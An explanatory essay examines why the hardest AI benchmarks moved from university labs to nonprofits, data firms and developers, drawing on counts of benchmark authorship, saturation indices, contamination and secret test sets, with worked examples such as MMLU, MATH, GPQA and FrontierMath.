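# Why the hardest AI benchmarks moved from university labs to nonprofits and companies

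## How AI benchmarks work and who made them before 2023

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Developers (the companies that train the strongest models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) announce most new models with a table of benchmark scores, and outsiders base much of what they believe about the pace of progress on those tables. Until about 2023, many of the tests in them came from university groups, often with a doctoral student as first author. Since then, many of the best-known hard tests have come from nonprofits, firms that sell training data, and the developers themselves. Measuring and explaining that shift requires some practical knowledge of how people build a benchmark and how it stops being useful.

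### One question and its score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which became one of the most widely cited tests of language models. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each question has four answer choices. One high school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, with the choices 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 76, but a student who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends will pick 75.

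Scoring takes no human judgement. Whoever runs the benchmark gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and a new question. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability counts as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers over 14,079 test questions, and random guessing earns about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-form text is hard to grade and has no agreed measure of quality.

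### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, usually because they all score near the top. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the leading scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. They call it stagnation when the leading scores are close together but low, since a new kind of model may spread them out again.

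Benchmarks with more questions can detect smaller differences between models. If two models each answer about 90% of questions correctly, and their scores are treated as independent samples, a gap of roughly 0.7 of a percentage point on MMLU's 14,079 questions is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. On a benchmark with 100 questions, the gap has to be about 8 points, which is most of the distance between 90% and a perfect score. The highest meaningful score is also below 100%, because some questions are faulty. A review summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found invalid questions in all nine of the benchmarks and subsets that the reviewers examined, including parts of MMLU.

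Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's items or answers. The model may then reproduce answers it has effectively memorised, in which case its score overstates how well it can handle new questions. This can happen without cheating, because developers train on huge amounts of web text and people often post copies of benchmark questions online. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that most popular benchmarks are static, meaning that the test set is public and never changes, so copies have years to spread.

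The obvious defence is a held-out set, a group of questions that the benchmark's maker keeps secret so that developers cannot train models on them. But outsiders then cannot check the questions for mistakes, and the maker, or someone the maker trusts, has to run every new model on them for as long as the benchmark is in use.

### The university method

MMLU was created because earlier language tests had become too easy. Researchers released GLUE, a collection of language tasks, in 2018, and the top models beat its human baseline within a year. Models beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE, its harder successor, in about the same time. Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and six co-authors at Berkeley, Columbia, Chicago and Illinois designed MMLU to test models on material that people have to study to learn.

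Graduate and undergraduate students gathered the benchmark's 15,908 questions by hand from free websites. The questions included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam, questions for undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Writing and checking a good medical exam question takes a doctor's time, but other people had already paid for that work. The paper's acknowledgements list two National Science Foundation awards, one of them a graduate fellowship, and a fellowship from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The group put the questions and code on the web and published the paper in 2021 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

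The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and three smaller versions scored close to the guessing rate. UnifiedQA, a smaller model tuned on other question sets, scored 48.9%. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using 95th-percentile exam results where they existed and educated guesses elsewhere. They expected the test to be an "enduring and informative goalpost".

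MMLU was a useful test for about three years. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark records, lists GPT-4 at 86.4% in March 2023 and Google's Gemini Ultra at 90% that December, level with the expert estimate. The best score on the site in early 2026 was 92.4%. Top scores are also high and close together on MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024 with ten answer choices per question. Stanford HAI reports that the fifteen best models all scored above 87% in early 2026, with the leader at 91.2%. Neither test is now much help in judging which frontier model is better.

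Hendrycks and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing, subject by subject, how much probability GPT-3 gave to the wording of the questions with how often it answered them correctly. Memorised questions should score high on both, but GPT-3 tended to be less accurate in subjects where it gave the wording higher probability. This was decent evidence about one model in 2020, but it could not cover later models, whose developers would be collecting training text from a web that now contained MMLU itself. The group promised to publish a list of question sources so that developers could avoid them, but it was up to the developers to do so.

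The same approach produced MATH a few months later. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, each with a worked solution, and set 5,000 of them aside as the test. Seven of the eight authors were at Berkeley, and Steven Basart was at the University of Chicago. On MATH, a model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one, and a program compares the final expression with the official answer, ignoring harmless differences such as two ways of typing the same fraction. The problems were again free. The Mathematical Association of America had created them over decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues argued in an appendix that the association had never enforced any rights over them.

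The human comparison and the training experiments were both small. Six university students, four of whom had co-written the paper and two of whom were friends or acquaintances, each spent an hour on 20 problems without a calculator. A student who did not like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The group trained each of its models in less than a day on eight graphics processors.

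Models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend and calculated that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%, more than twenty orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3. They concluded that progress would need new methods. As early as June 2022, Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, reached 50% by generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. MATH's hardest level includes problems from the AIME, an American invitational contest. By early 2026 the best models had reached or approached the human baseline on the AIME, according to Stanford HAI. A Google system had also earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad. MATH is now a historical reference point, much like MMLU.

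When university groups had no existing exam to use, they paid online workers to write questions. Stanford researchers collected more than 100,000 reading questions this way for SQuAD in 2016. The method suited questions that any careful reader could write and answer, but it is of little use for graduate-level physics.

### A university running models at scale

HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, was the largest university effort to run models on benchmark items, which is a separate job from writing them. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a paper with fifty authors, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, many of which were existing benchmarks. They measured calibration, bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy, and released every prompt and model output.

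The Stanford group ran HELM because published scores were not comparable. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no test in common. Even on a shared test, small differences in prompt wording could change the same model's score from 30% to 80%. The group tested every model with the same procedure and raised the average coverage to 96%.

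Running HELM took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for access to companies' models, and about 19,500 hours on graphics processors. If renting a processor cost one or two dollars an hour, the total was less than $100,000 before salaries, which a well-funded university centre could afford in 2022. Access and knowledge were harder constraints. HELM left out PaLM and Gopher, two closed models from Google and DeepMind that Liang and colleagues expected to do well, and they wrote that they had only a limited understanding of how contaminated the other models were by test data. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, now long obsolete, ranked first for accuracy.

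Companies and nonprofits also made AI benchmarks before 2023, so any measure of a shift away from universities has to start from a mix of all three. OpenAI published HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in 2021. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI had been making tests of science and common sense for years, and François Chollet wrote the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI while working at Google.

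### The makers who came later

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on AI models. According to *Making sense of AI*, the organisation's account of itself, it is now a research nonprofit that is funded by donations and commissioned work, runs its own evaluations and makes the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. METR, another nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can complete by itself. It uses agent benchmarks, in which the model takes many steps with tools instead of giving a single answer. Scale AI, a data company, pays people to write and label training and test material, which it sells to developers. Developers have also begun to write their own tests and revise other people's. OpenAI, for example, revised SWE-bench, a test of software repair that began at Princeton.

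The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI. Dan Hendrycks, the center's co-founder and director, was the first author of both MMLU and MATH. He took his doctorate at Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, according to SCAI's conference profile *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, and both supervisors co-authored the two benchmarks. He also advises Scale AI and the developer xAI, according to *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on MMLU while at Illinois, also co-authored Humanity's Last Exam. A count by affiliation would show a move from academia to the nonprofit sector, but some of that move is the same people doing similar work for a new employer.

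### The claim in four parts

The usual explanation for the shift combines several claims. They are easier to test separately because any of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. Authorship moved. The share of benchmark authors who work outside universities should have risen, and among the benchmarks that eleven model builders highlighted in 2025, Baack and colleagues count slightly more authors from industry than from academia. A single year's figure cannot show a change, and it leaves open whether the hardest tests moved more than the rest.

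2. Saturation created a demand for harder items. If so, makers should turn to harder material soon after the old tests stop separating models. This could explain why benchmarks became harder without explaining who makes them, since it was mostly academics who replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE and then with MMLU.

3. Hard items cost more than university labs could pay. MMLU and MATH were cheap because exam boards and competition organisers had already done the writing. Once models pass the exams that people sit, someone has to commission new questions from experts. The test of this claim is a comparison of budgets, and one awkward case for it is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a group at New York University paid specialists to write in 2023.

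4. Secret test sets favour standing organisations. A held-out set needs a keeper for years, and doctoral students graduate. For this to explain the shift, contamination must distort scores badly enough to make secrecy worth the trouble, and universities must be worse at keeping secrets than nonprofits or companies are. Stanford kept SQuAD's test questions hidden from 2016 onwards and asked entrants to submit their programs for scoring. That worked while entrants were willing to hand over their models, and the developers of today's closed models are not.

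## Counts of who writes benchmarks today

The most direct count of who makes AI benchmarks comes from Baack and colleagues, who looked up who wrote the 231 benchmarks that developers highlighted when releasing new models in 2025. They found that 43.9% of the authors were in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks that first appeared in 2025, the gap was wider, at 49.3% to 33.0%. But in a large review of conference papers, benchmark papers written only by academics outnumbered those written only by company researchers seven to one. The two results are compatible because the review covers the benchmarks that researchers publish rather than those that developers advertise.

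### The benchmarks that developers advertise

Baack and colleagues chose 11 organisations that build leading models. Seven are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The team read the press release or blog post for each of 139 model releases and recorded every benchmark named with a score in a main table or figure. They then found the paper that introduced each benchmark and sorted its authors' affiliations by sector. According to the documentation of their dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, they counted only core contributors where a paper distinguished them from other staff and advisers.

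The results, as percentages of authors, were:

| Benchmarks | Industry | Academia | Nonprofit | Other or unspecified | Independent | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, all | 43.9 | 39.0 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Overall, 2025 | 49.3 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| West, all | 52.3 | 38.2 | 9.1 | – | – | 0.4 |
| West, 2025 | 64.5 | 27.9 | 7.4 | – | – | 0.2 |
| China, all | 42.6 | 42.8 | 14.7 | – | – | – |
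| China, 2025 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 8.3 | – | – | – |

The "all" rows include the 2025 benchmarks, so they understate the difference between new and old benchmarks. About 28% of the benchmarks date from 2025. If those also had 28% of the authors, the older benchmarks had about 42% of their authors in industry and 41% in academia.

Baack and colleagues write that industry increasingly produces the benchmarks that developers highlight, but they acknowledge that one year of releases cannot establish a trend. An older benchmark is in the sample only if some developer still thought it worth advertising in 2025, while a new one can get in through a single announcement, and developers have an obvious reason to announce their own new tests straight away. For 36 of the 231 benchmarks, a developer that had wholly or partly created the test reported its own model's score on it. Nineteen of those 36 date from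 2025 and make up roughly 30% of that year's benchmarks, while the other 17 make up roughly 10% of the older ones. If some of these company tests drop out of announcements within a year or two, the benchmarks of 2025 will look more academic than they do now. Measuring a trend would require the same count for model releases from earlier years, such as 2021 and 2023.

The widest gap in the table, 64.5% to 27.9% for the West in 2025, requires careful interpretation. The paper describes the Western figures as covering benchmarks highlighted by Western model builders, but the dataset's documentation defines them as covering authors from the West. Under the second definition, the figure shows where Western authors work, not which benchmarks Western developers prefer. The regional figures also exclude independent authors and those in the "other or unspecified" column. Excluding the same people from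 the overall 2025 figures would raise industry's share from 49.3% to about 55%, so industry's share in the West is about 9 points above the comparable overall figure, not 15. In the Chinese figures for 2025, industry and academia are nearly equal.

Industry's overall lead is fragile because some authors have more than one affiliation. There were 198 such authors, or 8.1%, which implies about 2,440 authors in total. About 43 of the 198 were affiliated with both a university and a company, and about 73 with both a university and a nonprofit. If no one in these two groups is currently counted as academic, counting them all that way would put academia at 43.8% and industry at 42.1%. This is an extreme case, and such reclassification could not plausibly close the 16-point gap for 2025.

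The nonprofit share falls from 10.1% to 6.8% among new benchmarks and is lower for 2025 in both regions, which doesn't fit the idea that nonprofits have taken over from universities. Judging by the data, the nonprofit authors don't come mainly from new organizations either. University–nonprofit was the most common double affiliation, and Baack and colleagues attribute this to the Allen Institute for AI, whose staff usually also have a university post. The institute's benchmarks in the dataset include AI2 Diagrams from 2016 and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge from 2018. It is also one of the 11 model builders, so it can advertise its own benchmarks.

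FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the best-known hard tests from newer nonprofits, are both in the dataset, but two benchmarks have little effect on a total of about 2,440 authors. The count also isn't weighted by popularity. Humanity's Last Exam, which ranked ninth in popularity, gets no more weight per author than the 146 of the 231 benchmarks that only one developer used. AIME 2025, that year's edition of the mathematics contest, was the most popular benchmark and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, but it presumably adds no authors to the count because the dataset lists no paper for it. Nonprofits could therefore have become much more important among the few tests people discuss even as their share of benchmark authors fell.

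### The benchmarks that researchers publish

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The papers dated from 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and from 2020 to 2024 for the others. The team searched titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers, and cut these to 445 with the help of a language model and 29 expert reviewers. They mainly wanted to know whether benchmarks measure the abilities that their makers claim to measure, but the reviewers also noted who wrote each paper:

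- 230 papers had academic authors only
- 186 had a mixture of academic and industry authors
- 33 had industry authors only
- 4 fell into an "other" category.

These counts add up to 453, slightly more than the number of papers, but the difference is too small to matter. About 51% of the papers were purely academic, 41% were mixed and 7% came from industry alone. Academics took part in at least nine out of ten papers, and companies had at least one author on nearly half.

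This is strong evidence that universities still dominated published benchmark research through 2024, but much weaker evidence about the tests used to measure frontier models. As Bean and colleagues point out, a sample of conference papers misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It can also miss prominent academic work. GPQA, the graduate-level science test from New York University, was the second most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' sample, but it appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling, which the review did not cover. The reviewers also had no category for nonprofits, so they had to put any paper from the Allen Institute or Epoch AI in another category. The review therefore can't be used to tell whether nonprofits have replaced universities.

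### Ten benchmarks, two majorities

The two teams could have reached opposite conclusions from the same sample, because Bean and colleagues classified papers and Baack and colleagues counted authors. Suppose ten benchmarks come out in a year. Six are by university teams of five people, three are by teams of four university authors and eight company authors, and one is by a company team of 30. University teams would have written six of the ten papers on their own, but 54 of the 96 authors would work at companies.

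| Type of benchmark | Number | University authors | Company authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| University only | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Company only | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 10 | 42 | 54 |

A reviewer who classifies the papers finds six from academia, three mixed and one from industry, while one who counts authors finds that 54 of the 96, or 56%, work for companies. Both counts are correct. A third method averages the academic share of each of the ten benchmarks, so that a large team counts no more than a small one, and puts academia at 70%. Baack and colleagues' dataset includes the percentages for each benchmark, so anyone could make this calculation for the real sample.

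The gap can widen further when developers advertise only some of the benchmarks. If they advertise the company benchmark, the three collaborations and only two of the six university benchmarks, companies supply 54 of the remaining 76 authors, or 71%. That is 15 points higher than industry's share in the full set, although the tests and their authors haven't changed.

A benchmark with a long author list can make up a much larger share of a count of people than of a count of papers. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, used a public registry of benchmarks to build a network linking benchmarks, authors and institutions. BIG-bench connects directly to 18.8% of the network's 2,402 members, or about 450 people, but would be a single entry in a count of papers.

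BIG-bench also distorts the field's apparent growth. Cebrian and colleagues report fewer than 100 author mentions a year in benchmark papers until 2020, then 219 in 2021 and a peak of 688 in 2022. BIG-bench came out in 2022 and probably accounts for about two-thirds of that peak, so without it 2022 would look much like 2021. The field has still grown over the longer term. About 40 people contributed to the benchmarks of 2016, and by early 2025 the cumulative number of different authors had passed 1,800.

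Baack and colleagues' rule about core contributors protects their count from the worst of this problem. The rule matters for Humanity's Last Exam, which lists hundreds of authors, but it only works when a paper lists each author's contributions.

### How little the two samples overlap

*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) covers 997 benchmarks, more than four times as many as Baack and colleagues, but it does not record who made them, so it does not update the count of makers. Two of its four authors work at Mercor, a data company, and the other two at Copenhagen Business School. The four used a language model to check whether each benchmark tests the skills needed to work inside an organisation, such as getting approval from the right person or asking colleagues for information.

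It does help to measure the gap between published and advertised benchmarks. Barres and colleagues assembled three lists of prominent benchmarks:

- 321 from papers at the same six conferences between 2023 and 2026, all of which had won an award or been among those selected for special presentation
- 166 that at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had reported for their flagship models
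- 106 from two public indices that track model performance, run by Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI.

Only 13 of the 321 conference benchmarks (4%) were also in the indices or among those that developers reported. Those two lists overlapped with each other far more. The totals from Barres and colleagues imply that developers also reported 58 of the 106 benchmarks in the indices.

The 4% figure somewhat overstates the separation. The conference list starts in 2023, so it excludes MMLU and other older academic tests that developers continued to use. It also excludes GPQA, which appeared at a venue the list doesn't cover. Developers have also had little time to adopt benchmarks from 2026. Still, conference organisers chose these papers from more than 6,000 benchmark papers over the period, and nearly all the chosen papers were missing from the lists that developers and index-keepers use. A university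 group can win a prize at a top conference for a benchmark without any leading developer announcing a score on it.

The academic share of benchmarks in model announcements could therefore fall even if universities were making as many as before, because developers may be choosing other people's. An explanation of the shift has to cover both the supply of new tests and developers' choices among them, and some of the usual explanations address only one. The cost of writing hard questions affects what universities can supply, while saturation affects what developers choose, since a company gains little by advertising 91% on a test where its rivals also score 91%.

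### Influence within a small group

Participation in benchmark-making has broadened, but influence has remained concentrated. Cebrian and colleagues tried to measure this with a score for each benchmark:

score = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

GitHub stars roughly indicate programmers' interest, and the logarithms keep a few very famous benchmarks from outweighing the rest. Cebrian and colleagues divided each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions and added up each institution's shares. By their calculation, 3 of 424 institutions held nearly half of the total, and the top ten held more than 60%. More than 300 held less than 0.1% each.

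The general finding of high concentration is more believable than the exact shares, which deserve little trust. Cebrian and colleagues asked a language model for each author's main affiliation, giving it only the author's name and the paper's title and year. They warn that mistakes at this step could change the results. Their statistics also conflict. They report that the top institution holds 31% of the total, which by itself would contribute 0.096 to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the squared shares. Yet they report an index of only 0.042 for the whole distribution.

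Their list of the ten best-connected institutions shows which sectors are represented, though they do not divide benchmarks into academic and industrial ones. It includes three companies (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Tsinghua, the University of Washington and Peking University). The tenth entry is a category for unknown affiliations, and no nonprofit appears. However, the registry includes only benchmarks with public data and code, which makes organisations that keep their questions secret less likely to appear.

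Dan Hendrycks tops the list of the ten best-connected individuals, six of whom co-authored MMLU. A job move like his can therefore shift some of the best-known benchmarks between sectors while barely changing the sector shares in a count of 2,440 authors. This may help explain why the nonprofit share in Baack and colleagues' table is small and shrinking, even though Hendrycks's nonprofit made the prominent Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI.

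Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how concentration might arise. At each step, a simulated researcher either published a new benchmark or used an existing one, preferring popular tests but disliking overused ones. When almost nobody created new benchmarks, one test came to dominate. Even a low rate of new benchmarks ended that dominance, while a stronger dislike of overused tests made little difference. The actual rate since 2021 has been far higher, and Cebrian and colleagues estimate that concentration among benchmarks fell by about 14% a year, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The model may leave out something important, such as developers' ability to choose which scores appear in their announcements.

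### The wider move into industry

Industry's share of AI research was growing well before 2023, so benchmark authors might have moved into companies even if nothing about benchmarks had changed. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued that companies were gaining control over the technology's future. Eastwood, summarising their argument for MIT's business school, wrote that academia and industry had fairly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s, but that the balance shifted significantly towards industry over the decade before the paper. Companies had more computing power and data, which also made it easier for them to hire researchers.

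*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists "key benchmarks" among the areas where industry was gaining influence. That could mean that companies were writing the tests, or only that their models were getting the best scores, which would not be evidence that authorship had moved.

Other studies also find a shift toward industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews earlier counts of AI papers and concludes that, although their methods differ, papers by companies, alone or with universities, are increasing significantly. The shift is largest in model-building. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) examines 173 notable models and attributes 25 state-of-the-art models in 2022 to industry teams and 2 to academic teams.

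Universities have kept a much larger role in writing benchmarks than in training leading models. Academics were 39% of the authors even in Baack and colleagues' sample, which consists of tests that model builders, most of them companies, chose for their own announcements. The comparison is loose because it sets a share of authors against a share of teams, but the difference is large. A plausible reason is that training a leading model takes enormous computing power, while writing a test mainly takes people who know the subject.

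Companies hired so many AI researchers that we would expect some benchmark authorship to move to industry for that reason alone. Industry's lead is therefore weaker evidence that saturation, cost or secrecy caused the move. Those three explanations are needed only for any change beyond what hiring would produce, such as hard benchmarks moving faster than easy ones.

### Easy and hard tests in the same count

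The existing counts cannot show whether hard benchmarks moved faster than easy ones, because none of them measures difficulty. Baack and colleagues' dataset includes both FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from 2024, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test from 2019, and gives their authors equal weight. The table would look the same if industry wrote most of the easy instruction-following tests and academics wrote most of the hard science questions, or the reverse.

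Counting popular benchmarks is a poor way to count hard ones. MMLU and MATH were both among the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, although neither still seriously challenged the best models. A better count would classify each benchmark by the leading models' scores when it came out, then compare who made the hard ones each year. The dataset already has publication dates and affiliations for most benchmarks, but it lacks a consistent record of how hard each test was at first and how long it stayed hard.

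## Measurements of how fast benchmarks saturate

By autumn 2025, the best models' scores were tightly bunched on 29 of 60 well-known text benchmarks, according to a study by Akhtar and colleagues that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers gave each benchmark a saturation score so that they could compare old tests with new ones and public tests with secret ones. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 technical reports that developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests that had up-to-date leaderboards and had appeared in at least five reports, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The sample therefore leans towards benchmarks that developers kept using.

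### From two scores to an index

The index sets the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark against the amount of noise one would expect in those scores. The calculation has five steps:

1. Write the best score as s1 and the fifth-best as s5, both as fractions, and the number of items as n.
2. Replace n with a smaller "effective size", √n.
3. Estimate the standard error of the difference: SE = √{[s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)] / √n}.
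4. Divide the gap by that error: R = (s1 − s5) / SE.
5. Convert the ratio to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

S is 1 if the five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. An S of 0.7 means the gap is about 0.6 of a standard error.

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89%. The result depends heavily on the length of the test:

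| Items | Effective size | Standard error | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 9.3 points | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.1 points | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The same three-point gap counts as very high saturation on the short test but only moderate saturation on the long one, because luck affects scores more on short tests.

Step 2 uses the square root of n, whereas the usual formula for a standard error uses n itself. With the usual formula, the standard error on the long test would be 0.4 points and the gap would be about seven standard errors, which is strong evidence that the first model was better. Akhtar and colleagues shrink n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise get extremely low scores. As a result, the index exaggerates the noise on every benchmark, and most of all on the large ones.

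The index also leaves out half of the team's definition of saturation, which requires scores to be both close together and near the ceiling. Only closeness has a meaningful effect on the result. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test, gets an S of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as probable stagnation. Some of the 29 "saturated" benchmarks may likewise have plenty of room above the top models' scores.

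S can also be low for a test that the best model has nearly solved. FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, has 41 unpublished problems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists Tier 4 scores for five models, ranging from 73.2% to 97.6%. The top score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems. But because the fifth model is so far behind, S is about 0.18, which indicates low saturation. The test can still rank the weaker models, but it can barely measure further improvement in the best one.

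### What the 60 benchmarks show

Of the 29 benchmarks with high saturation, 14 were in the very high group. Akhtar and colleagues checked how much these labels depend on their choices by recalculating the index in other ways. The ranking of benchmarks barely changed, with correlations of about 0.9. But when they used n instead of √n, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation groups, though most of those that moved went to a neighbouring group. Using n can only lower S, so the count of 29 would fall or stay the same. "Nearly half" is therefore only a rough description of how crowded the leaderboards were, and judging them by eye would probably give a similar answer.

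Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that also included popularity, answer format, language and several other properties. The age effect was modest. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Even a new benchmark that developers adopted therefore had a substantial chance of failing to separate the top five models before it was two years old.

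The effect of test size is harder to interpret because n is part of the formula. If the scores stay the same, a longer test must get a lower S, so some of the relationship is just arithmetic. Writing more items is still good advice, but it is hard for makers of frontier benchmarks to follow. On Tier 4's 41 problems, two models that each solve about 90% have to differ by roughly 13 points, or five to six problems, before the gap is statistically significant. Adding a few hundred problems would fix this, but someone would have to find and pay mathematicians to write them.

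Akhtar and colleagues found little support for several popular explanations of saturation. Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests with free-form answers. English-only tests appeared more saturated than multilingual ones, but the multilingual tests were 16 months newer on average. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the relationship was not significant after adjusting for age.

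### Secret tests and expert questions

Two of the study's findings bear on why benchmark-making might have moved, though the evidence for both is thin. According to the abstract, expert curation affects how well a benchmark resists saturation, but whether the test data is public does not. If so, expensive expert questions would be worth buying, and secret test sets would be less useful than their makers hope.

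Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and 29 of the 60 were saturated. Even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, the result would miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, because four benchmarks chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values themselves, which can reveal more than a count of saturated benchmarks, but four private benchmarks are still too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy.

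Keeping a test secret stops models from memorising the answers, but they can still get better at the subject. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, whose problems are almost all unpublished. A secret benchmark can therefore saturate quickly even if it has prevented memorisation. Evaluators still rely on secrecy. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs models on many benchmarks and combines the results into an index, announced in October that private test sets or held-out answers now account for 60% of its index, a majority for the first time.

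Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, but the case for expert questions is weakened by significant age differences between the types of curation, with tests by online workers older on average. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim than the abstract, stating only that expert design "may improve robustness". The supporting examples are two expert-curated benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure: ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks from 2022.

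That was true as of around autumn 2025. The paper's example scores for GPQA include Claude 4.5 and GLM 4.6, which came out in late September 2025, but not Gemini 3, which followed in November. The data for MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, end with even older models.

ARC-AGI soon became saturated. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version. Even if the test had 10,000 puzzles, S would be about 0.77, and with fewer it would be higher. On ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor, the same models score between 89.2% and 95.0%. Akhtar and colleagues cite both versions under a single entry, so it is unclear how long the puzzles they scored had been available. BIG-Bench Hard is not in OpenAI's table, so its current saturation is harder to judge.

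Humanity's Last Exam, another expert-written test, had an S of 0.22 in the study. The published figures imply that the best score was then about 38% and the fifth-best about 26%. By September 2026, the top five scores with tools such as web search ranged from about 57% to 65%, which would put S at roughly 0.5. Four of those five scores belong to Anthropic models, so the comparison is imperfect, but the leaders have clearly moved closer together. Expert questions probably last longer than questions written by online workers, but the study doesn't show how much longer, and its best example held for less than a year.

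### Four lifespans

Following a few benchmarks from release measures saturation speed more directly than a snapshot of many benchmarks at different ages, but someone has to decide what counts as near the ceiling. For MMLU, a reasonable marker is the estimated expert score of 89.8%. For GPQA, the date in the table is the judgement of Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Released | Score on the way | Near the ceiling | Time taken | Latest top score found |
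|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 86.4%, March 2023 | December 2023 | 39 months | 92.4%, early 2026 |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 87.7%, autumn 2025 | Winter 2025 | About 2 years | 96.0%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath (Tier 4 scores) | November 2024 | 13%, October 2025 | September 2026 | 22 months | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | About 38%, late 2025 | Not reached | – | 65.0% with tools, September 2026 |

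The GPQA scores are for its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. GPT-4, the best model in the original paper, scored 38.8%. In a podcast discussion, Burnham argued that GPQA had lasted impressively well for a test written before today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models raised scores sharply but didn't saturate the test, while some supposedly hard mathematics tests saturated at once. Burnham credits the effort behind GPQA, in which several experts reviewed each question and specialists in other sciences tried to answer it.

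GPQA was already highly saturated in autumn 2025 by Akhtar and colleagues' index. They list it with 564 questions, although the Diamond subset has only 198. The mistake doesn't change the label, since S is about 0.80 with 564 questions and 0.88 with 198. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May 2026. In OpenAI's September table, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven answers on 198 questions.

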